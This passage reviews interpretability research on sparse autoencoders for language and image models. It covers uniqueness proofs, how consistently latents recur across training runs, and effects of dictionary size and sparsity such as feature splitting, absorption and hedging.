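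The first published proof also had a flaw, which Nelson and colleagues found after the paper's acceptance, while translating the proofs into the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption about variation required k sufficiently different codes among the vectors that share a set of active latents in one SAE. But the other SAE could assign those k vectors to different sets, and then no single subspace in it would have to match. The corrected assumption requires the codes to fill a region of positive volume. Because the other SAE has only finitely many sets to divide that region among, at least one part must be large enough to contain k sufficiently different codes.

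Lean has checked the matching argument and the error bounds. The Lean proof also shows that two assumptions are unnecessary: that activations are the best possible fit, and that any two latents occur in sets that don't overlap. The step from the corrected assumption to the conditions used in Lean has still been proved only on paper.

### Codes from a single pass

Finding the best sparse code for a vector is a hard search problem, even with a known dictionary. Classical methods solve it separately for each vector, usually in many steps. An SAE's encoder is amortised, meaning that it applies one fast formula, learned during training, to every vector. The formula is linear except for the step that sets most latents to zero. In the first worked example, an encoder of this kind turned 2d₁ + d₂ into the code (1.5, 0, 0), although the dictionary allowed an exact code with two active latents.

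Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed SAEs that have no biases and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. They proved that these SAEs uniquely recover the true features in the limit where features become extremely rare, provided that no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity. In that limit, almost every nonzero vector has a single active feature, so features don't interfere with each other.

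They also give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Three features at 120 degrees to one another have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same vector, and no method can recover the original strengths from the vector alone. But a better encoder could have returned 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the vector exactly with two active latents.

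For a unique best answer to be useful, training must also find it. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) introduced a training algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often that latent fires. They proved that it recovers all the features when the data are sparse, non-negative combinations of nearly perpendicular features and meet further conditions. They also ran a practical version on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, where the true features are unknown and the proof's assumptions can't be confirmed.

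### Synthetic data and real activations

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a standard TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. AbsTopK keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on departures from isometry. iSAE-ME also replaces the single encoding pass with five steps, each of which corrects the previous code.

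The experiments used several copies of each autoencoder design, trained from different random seeds, always with 4,096 latents, 768 dimensions and k = 40. The synthetic data were exact sparse sums of random directions. The real data came from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

In the table, direction match is the average absolute cosine between paired decoder directions from two runs. Code overlap is the number of paired latents active in both codes, divided by the number active in either. The last column gives code overlap when a classical step-by-step solver computes the codes from the two learned dictionaries.

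| Data and SAE | Squared error | Direction match | Code overlap | Overlap with classical solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M: TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
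| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2: TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

On the synthetic data, the encoder was clearly what limited agreement between runs. Two AbsTopK runs learned nearly the same directions, and the classical solver found nearly the same codes from both sets, but the SAEs' own encoders agreed on only about half. With five encoding steps, the runs became almost identical. The poor result for plain TopK is less informative because half of the synthetic strengths were negative, so TopK would have needed two latents for each of the 4,096 directions and had only one.

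The same remedy made agreement worse on real activations. On both Pythia and DINOv2, iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest code overlap, below even plain TopK's. On Pythia, its codes were still closer together than TopK's by total distance, which gives large activations more weight, so much of the disagreement probably involved weakly active latents. On DINOv2, its codes were slightly further apart than TopK's by that measure too.

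The isometry penalty had mixed effects. Nelson and colleagues measure departures from isometry with a score that is 0 for perpendicular directions and about 0.10 for 80 random ones. On Pythia, the penalty improved this score from 0.183 to 0.114, but code overlap fell from 0.63 to 0.53. On DINOv2, overlap rose from 0.52 to 0.59. The score averages over sampled sets, whereas the theorem depends on the worst set, so a good score doesn't show that the theorem's condition holds.

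Allowing negative activations helped most on Pythia. At an overlap of 0.40, roughly 23 of the 40 latents active in one run had an active partner in the other, and at 0.63, roughly 31 did. The changes made little difference to probing scores, which ranged from 0.906 to 0.909 across the four designs.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from training, which may not find the best solution, though they say their SAEs may also be too small. Another possible explanation is that real activations aren't exact sparse sums. Many dictionaries would then fit them almost equally well, and a more flexible encoder could reach more of these dictionaries. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

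### Features that never occur without each other

When one feature never occurs without another, the problem would remain even if a larger or better-trained SAE reduced the error and a better encoder found better codes. For example, every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is also a mention of a bridge. If a model has one feature for each, any two activation vectors that contain the specific feature also contain the general one. The specific feature is therefore never the only one they share, which violates the assumption about overlapping sets. It also never occurs without the general feature, which violates Hillar and Sommer's requirement that every combination occurs.

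In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) studies which dictionaries could be optimal in such cases, meaning that no small change would lower the training loss. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, but nothing about how the data arose. One necessary condition for optimality compares the angles between latents with the values that the other latents take while a given latent is off. Latents easily meet this condition if the others can still take their full range of values when one is off.

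A latent that fires only while another is active can't meet this condition. For two latents, the condition would require their directions to be identical, which would make them one latent. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate latents for "bridge" and "Golden Gate Bridge" that fire exactly when those features are present, even if the model represents both. It has to divide the same activations differently, for example with one latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for all other bridges.

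Whether a dictionary is optimal also depends on the text. Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions on their training data, but failed them more often as the data became less similar to it. Nelson and colleagues likewise limit their theorem to the training distribution, so a dictionary that two runs agree on for that distribution could still give unstable codes on unfamiliar inputs.

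## Do two training runs find the same features?

No SAE trained on a real model is known to meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, so researchers test directly whether training runs agree. They train the same SAE several times on the same activation vectors, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights, and compare the resulting dictionaries. If the latents are the model's own features, the dictionaries should match.

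### How researchers match latents

The order of latents is arbitrary, so researchers match them across runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in run A with the closest latent in run B, so several latents in A can have the same match. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose latent a₁ in run A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.3 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.8 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Under nearest-neighbour matching, both latents pair with b₁ and count as found again. One-to-one matching maximises total similarity, so it pairs a₂ with b₁ and a₁ with b₂ (0.8 + 0.3 is more than 0.9 + 0.1), and only a₂ has a close partner. Such conflicts are uncommon. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the two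 methods matched almost the same share of latents.

Two features usually count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This is far above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14. But it is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, and raising the threshold lowers the measured agreement.

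Latents with similar decoder directions can also fire on different tokens. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. This stricter test can greatly reduce the number of latents counted as shared. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test.

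### Why estimates of agreement differ

By the strict test, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Comparing more runs raised the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in the other eight.

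Agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its label could tell passages that activated it from passages that didn't 86.5% of the time. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a universal list of features.

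Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched decoder directions one-to-one across training runs and averaged the cosine similarities, ignoring sign. For TopK SAEs, the average was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B.

Both results can be right, partly because an average cosine of 0.82 does not mean that runs share 82% of their latents. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.64, the average would be 0.82, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also did not require the encoders to match.

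The SAEs differed too. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, and they reported the most consistent setting for each design. For TopK this was k = 20, the sparsest they tried. Agreement was also higher with small dictionaries and low k in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The higher figure is therefore what SAEs can achieve when their settings are chosen for consistency, and a large dictionary trained for other purposes may not match it.

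The two teams also rank the designs differently. Song and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, well below the figure for TopK SAEs. Many latents in the ReLU SAEs rarely or never fired. Training hardly shapes the directions of these latents, but they count equally in the average.

Even for a single layer of one model, the training recipe can greatly affect how many features recur across runs. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the third layer of Pythia-70M, and fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with half as many latents on the same layer, and about 64% of the latents had such a match in both of two other runs. Training length was one important factor. Among latents that matched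 in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

A training run can be too short even if its reconstruction error has leveled off. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, this can happen while the similarity between decoder directions from different runs is still within 1.5% of that expected for random dictionaries.

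A smaller dictionary can also raise the percentage of shared latents. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, the strictly shared portion of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents died. At k = 40, about 1,700 survived, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have given similar results.

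### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Comparing two runs shows how many latents recur, but not how reliably any particular one does. For Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the answer was to train 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They gave every latent in a chosen run a reappearance rate:

reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a decoder direction at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95

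On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell between these thresholds.

Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The SAE's design mattered more, as the table shows for SAEs of the same size with similar numbers of active latents.

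| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most reproducible, but it reconstructs the activations worst. JumpReLU loses little reconstruction accuracy and has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK.

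Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Typical labels for unstable latents were "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Labels for stable ones more often described phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "the phrase 'no longer'". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable latents' labels and 11% of the stable ones'. Using only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

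Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised the model's next-token loss only modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm. This is strong evidence that the typical unstable latent matters little, but the latents were chosen at random, so the test could have missed a few important ones.

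When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared across runs fell sharply. Heap and colleagues had found, using other models, that labels can still score well when the weights are random. A high reappearance rate is therefore better evidence than a good label that a latent reflects something the model learned.

### Shared subspaces and pooled dictionaries

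An unstable latent has no close match in other runs, but its direction may still lie in a region that all the runs cover. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each group of latents effectively fills. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, a sample of stable latents filled about 620 dimensions, and an equally large sample of unstable latents filled about 450 to 500. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents described other runs' unstable latents almost as well as their own.

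They explain this with a small artificial example of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions and the other twenty lie in one plane. Different SAEs found nearly the same directions for the eighty, but their latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though each SAE's latents together covered much the same plane. This is the mixing described earlier. A concept that occupies a curved surface instead of a single direction could have a similar effect.

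The example shows that mixing can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it produces all of them. The GPT-2 evidence is also weaker than the example suggests, because 450 to 500 dimensions is a large part of a 768-dimensional space. A random 500-dimensional subspace contains on average 65% of the squared length of any direction in that space, so two runs would overlap considerably by chance.

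The same team used the repeated runs to build a more reproducible dictionary. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates, and trained the resulting dictionary for about two million more tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same two million tokens.

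On standard benchmarks, the pooled dictionary scored about as well as an ordinary one. It scored 0.673 against 0.656 on single-latent probing, a difference within the noise that Chanin measured on another SAE. Stability therefore need not reduce reconstruction quality, provided there is enough compute for several training runs. The final training made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

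### Crowded latents are more stable

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs on each of several small models and tried to predict which latents from one run would reappear in both of the others and which would reappear in neither.

The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between the latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M, crowding ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency and 50% for guessing. Combining crowding with firing frequency and four other easily computed statistics raised the figure to 87%. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2 Small, at 70%.

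Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run uses many latents to represent, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the initialisation.

Two checks suggest that latents in crowded regions don't match better just because they have more chances of finding a match. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted which latents had the best matches. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

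This result suggests that mixing is not the main cause of instability. In the artificial example, the unstable features are the crowded ones, with twenty sharing a plane. If the same were true throughout Pythia or GPT-2, crowded latents should be less stable. However, the check on firing patterns covers only latents that had a match, so it shows that stable latents are the same from run to run, but not what the unstable ones are.

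### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Latents that point in the same direction and fire on the same tokens should have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by ablating a latent, separately ablating its match from another run, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

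At DINOv2's sixth layer, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at SigLIP's eleventh and 70% for a smaller dictionary at DINOv2's eleventh. No pair passed when Li matched latents to SAEs with random decoder directions. In the first three settings, every pair that passed had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. But at DINOv2's sixth layer, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed, so a close match in direction doesn't guarantee the same effect.

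Li also tried to replace each latent with a combination of latents from the other run, which might reproduce its effect if that run had split the latent into several or mixed it with others. A weighted sum of every latent in the other dictionary made few of the failing pairs pass. At DINOv2's sixth layer, the number of passing pairs rose from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. This is evidence against the simplest kind of splitting or mixing, at least in image models. It doesn't rule out mixing in general, because each latent's encoder has its own cut-off. A sum of the other run's activations may therefore not follow the original latent's activation, even if the directions span the same subspace.

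### Noise, mixing or an incomplete sample

Noise probably explains some unstable latents but not all of them. A noise latent is a direction that one run happened to learn and that corresponds to nothing in particular. The weak effects of unstable latents fit this explanation. But some unstable latents have accurate labels, and the pooled dictionary became partly unstable again when further training improved its reconstruction.

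If mixing is the cause, each run represents the same structure with different directions. The overlapping subspaces and the artificial example support this explanation, but the results on crowding and on combined latents are evidence against it as a general one.

A third possibility is that the model has more features than the dictionary can hold, so each run learns a different sample of them. Song and colleagues illustrated this with 80 latents and 800 artificial features. The average cosine was only 0.60 between runs, but 0.75 between the latents and the true features. If this explanation is right, rare features, which dictionaries tend to miss, should be the least stable. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

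The labels that Gerasimov and colleagues collected fit this reading well. English has thousands of possible word beginnings, and a dictionary with room for only some of them might include a latent for "Tro" in one run and a latent for "Whit" in the next, and both could be real.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that larger dictionaries leave out less and so should agree more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. One possible reply is that larger dictionaries also include rarer features, and there are many more of these to choose from, so two runs are less likely to pick the same ones. No experiment has yet separated this effect from mixing. A test could take an unstable latent with a precise label and check whether other runs have no latent for that property or split it among several.

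### Runs can agree on the wrong directions

A dictionary has to be stable across training runs to count as the list of a model's features, because two different lists can't both be complete and free of extras. An individual latent can still be one of those features even if other runs don't find it. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 artificial features, the latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because each run used its spare latents differently.

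On artificial data, agreement between runs is often a sign that they have found the true features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true dictionary. But artificial data usually consist of exact sparse sums, which is the structure an SAE assumes. If real activations are structured differently, every run may find the same wrong features.

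In the earlier example, an L1 penalty favoured a mixed pair of directions over the true pair. Successful training runs would all learn the mixed pair, giving a reappearance rate of 1. The high stability of ReLU SAEs in the table above could therefore come partly from a strong shared bias.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their runs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match, so agreement might be lower if the data order also varied between runs. Even when the directions agree, the encoders may produce different codes, as Nelson and colleagues found.

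Some runs also share a starting point. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed. Another group had found that latents in these SAEs match from one layer to the next, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed. Li cites a similar finding about archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to examples in the training data to make the directions reproducible. Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of these SAEs to their initialisation and the metric used to score them.

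## Do the features change with the size and sparsity of the dictionary?

Even with the same settings, two SAEs differ in many of their latents. Researchers also have to choose the settings, mainly how many latents the dictionary has and how many can be active at once, and the language model doesn't determine which values are right. If latents are the model's own features, a larger dictionary should contain the latents of a smaller one and add features that the smaller one missed.

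Larger dictionaries add latents, but they also replace some of those found in smaller dictionaries. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained SAEs of eight sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The smallest, with 768 latents, had one latent for days of the week. An SAE with 49,152 latents had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the average of their directions was close to the smaller SAE's weekday direction. Researchers call this feature splitting. Whether "weekday" counts as a feature therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

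### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they "stitched" latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. The error falls if the smaller SAE had missed what the new latent represents, and rises if the smaller SAE already represented it, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

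In the smallest of these comparisons, Bussmann and Leask separately added each latent from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no match in the smaller SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding them one at a time lowered the reconstruction error in 628 cases, and adding all 657 together cut it by almost 10%. Of the other 879 latents, 598 raised the error when added individually. One of the 657 fired on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fired on words like "suggest" and "note".

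Latents that resemble old ones can replace them but can't simply be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues went from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288 by alternately adding new latents and replacing old latents with similar ones. On average, both kinds of step reduced the error.

There is strong evidence that the small dictionaries are incomplete, but the evidence for the division into new and old latents is weaker. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 by inspection (they used 0.4 for Gemma Scope), and 281 of the supposedly redundant latents also lowered the error. Some of the 657 latents classed as new may be new only because the larger SAE had a different random start.

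### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were compounds. The training loss can favour such compounds. Suppose a model represents colours and shapes along perpendicular directions, and a token has "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each. A dictionary with separate latents for "blue" and "square" incurs an L1 penalty of 2, while a dictionary with a single "blue square" latent incurs a penalty of only 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine latents can therefore lower its loss by learning the nine combinations instead of the six individual properties.

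Leask and colleagues looked for compound latents by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

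The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. That is far more than chance, since four directions out of 2,304 could explain less than 10% of the variance of random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But nearly half the variance remains unexplained, and the explained part might reflect how the model arranges its features. A model might store Einstein as one feature and place it near other scientists because they are related. The Einstein latent could then still match a single feature of the model, even though the meta-SAE can decompose it.

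### When a general latent falls silent

Splitting a feature into several latents does little harm if together they cover everything the feature did. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and a lower-case l, and anyone who wants to detect both can combine them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more harmful kind of split in another Gemma Scope SAE. One of its latents fires on most tokens that start with S, and someone who looked through its examples would label it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" fires, and its direction includes a component of "starts with S".

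The direction of the "short" latent includes a "starts with S" component, which supplies the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" latent should have supplied. The researchers tested this by asking the model for the first letter of "short" and ablating latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, and the effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

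The sparsity penalty rewards it whenever one feature never occurs without another. Let p be the direction of the general feature and c that of the specific one, perpendicular and of length one. Consider a dictionary with the directions

d₁ = p and d₂ = c + δp,

where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a token with both features at strength 1, the activations 1 − δ and 1 give

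(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c,

which is exact for every δ. The L1 cost is 2 − δ, so full absorption halves it. With decoder directions fixed at length one, the saving is smaller, but the cost still falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one.

More capacity doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. In a toy experiment with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one. When the strength of the general feature varied a little, absorption became partial. The general latent still fired alongside the specific one, but weakly, and it didn't fire when the general feature was weaker than usual.

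To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly but for which none of that letter's latents activated. They counted a case only if a single other latent, whose direction partly aligned with the probe's, had by far the largest ablation effect. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of them in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. *SAEBench* has since made absorption one of its standard tests. Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants a latent to flag every instance of deception, for example, because the exceptions are arbitrary and can't be found by looking at the examples that activate the latent.

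### When one latent has to cover two features

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but it has the fault of mixing correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. When features are correlated, mixing them gives such an SAE a lower squared error than learning some cleanly and ignoring the rest.

One of their examples has a single latent and the same kind of nested features as before. The general feature p occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with c on 10%. Let the latent's direction make an angle θ with p, tilted towards c, and let its activation be the best possible one for each token. The average squared error is then

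0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

A latent that points exactly along p has an error of 0.10. The lowest error, 0.070, comes at about 17 degrees from p, where the latent is mostly p with some c mixed in. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same tokens as the pure one. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, and a sparsity penalty doesn't prevent that either.

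To estimate how common hedging is in real SAEs, the researchers took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent had been partly representing a missing feature, its direction should shift once that feature gets its own latent. They measured how far old directions moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE trained for equally long without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined as SAEs got larger but had not reached zero at 65,536 latents.

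Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off. Their nested inner dictionaries reduce absorption, but each one is a small SAE, so it has more hedging.

### When too few latents may fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the number of features actually active on an average token, and that setting it lower corrupts the dictionary. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, because sparser codes are easier to read but less accurate.

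If the nested features are given two latents, of which only one may fire, the true directions p and c leave an error of 1 on every token that has both features. The directions p and (p + c)/√2 leave no error on those tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same effect in a toy model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had badly mixed latents and a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction at a given low L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. They also proved that below the correct L0, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts there moves away from it.

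An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but less thoroughly. With L0 at 18 in the toy model, many latents were still correct. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training recovered the true features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and rose never fully did.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. The researchers propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, because they expect latents with the same features mixed into them to overlap more. In the toy model, the proxy was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Probing with a few latents also worked best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

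The figure of 200 is uncertain. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the proxy was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the right one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which suggests that no single value is best for all of them. The first-letter experiments support a lower L0, since single latents tracked letters best at 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second. Agreement between seeds also supports a lower L0, as it was highest in Song and colleagues' sparsest TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M. But if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, those dictionaries may agree partly because they learned the same mixtures.

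### A theory of atomic features

These results seem to count against the idea that a model has one true list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such a list may still exist, and that we should expect splitting and mixing when a dictionary is too small or too sparse to hold it.

The analysis starts from one postulate, an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation vector is a weighted sum of M fixed directions, with no error term. The terms of this sum are called atoms. At most K of the weights are non-zero, and none is negative. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, so that clearly different sparse sets of weights give clearly different activation vectors.

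Their first theorem concerns alternative dictionaries that satisfy the same isometry condition and reproduce every vector exactly. It assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, any alternative needs at least K active latents, and one with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K on some inputs. This is a stronger kind of uniqueness than Hillar and Sommer had shown, because they ruled out only alternatives of the same size and sparsity.

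The theory and the "blue square" example differ in what they assume about strengths. A single direction for "blue square" can reproduce a token with equal amounts of blue and square, but not one that is strongly blue and faintly square. If strengths vary, the nine-latent dictionary is still sparser, but it no longer reconstructs every token exactly.

The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Suppose a dictionary of m directions, with at most K active, has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. If no atom always brings another with it, the dictionary recovers every atom for which

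pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

As the dictionary size m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the set of recovered atoms grows, starting with the most common. A small dictionary would therefore already contain real atoms, along with mixtures that a larger one would separate into atoms.

Lean files accompany the proofs, but with K = 32 the constant C in the proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any dictionary that anyone could train. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is loose, and their simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than it guarantees. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect a pattern, but researchers still have to check whether it appears.

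A third theorem extends the result to nested features, which the second excludes. It shows that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire when the general feature is present and latents that fire when each specific feature is present. It guarantees less about directions, because one can subtract some of the general direction from the specific one and raise the general latent's activation to compensate. This doesn't change when each latent fires, but steering with the specific latent would then partly suppress the general feature.

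Absorption does the reverse, adding the general direction to the specific one. The theorem excludes it by allowing the specific feature to be stronger than the general one, in which case the general latent would need a negative activation to correct the sum. In the toy models that produced absorption, the two features were equal or nearly equal in strength. Neither side has measured which assumption fits real language models.

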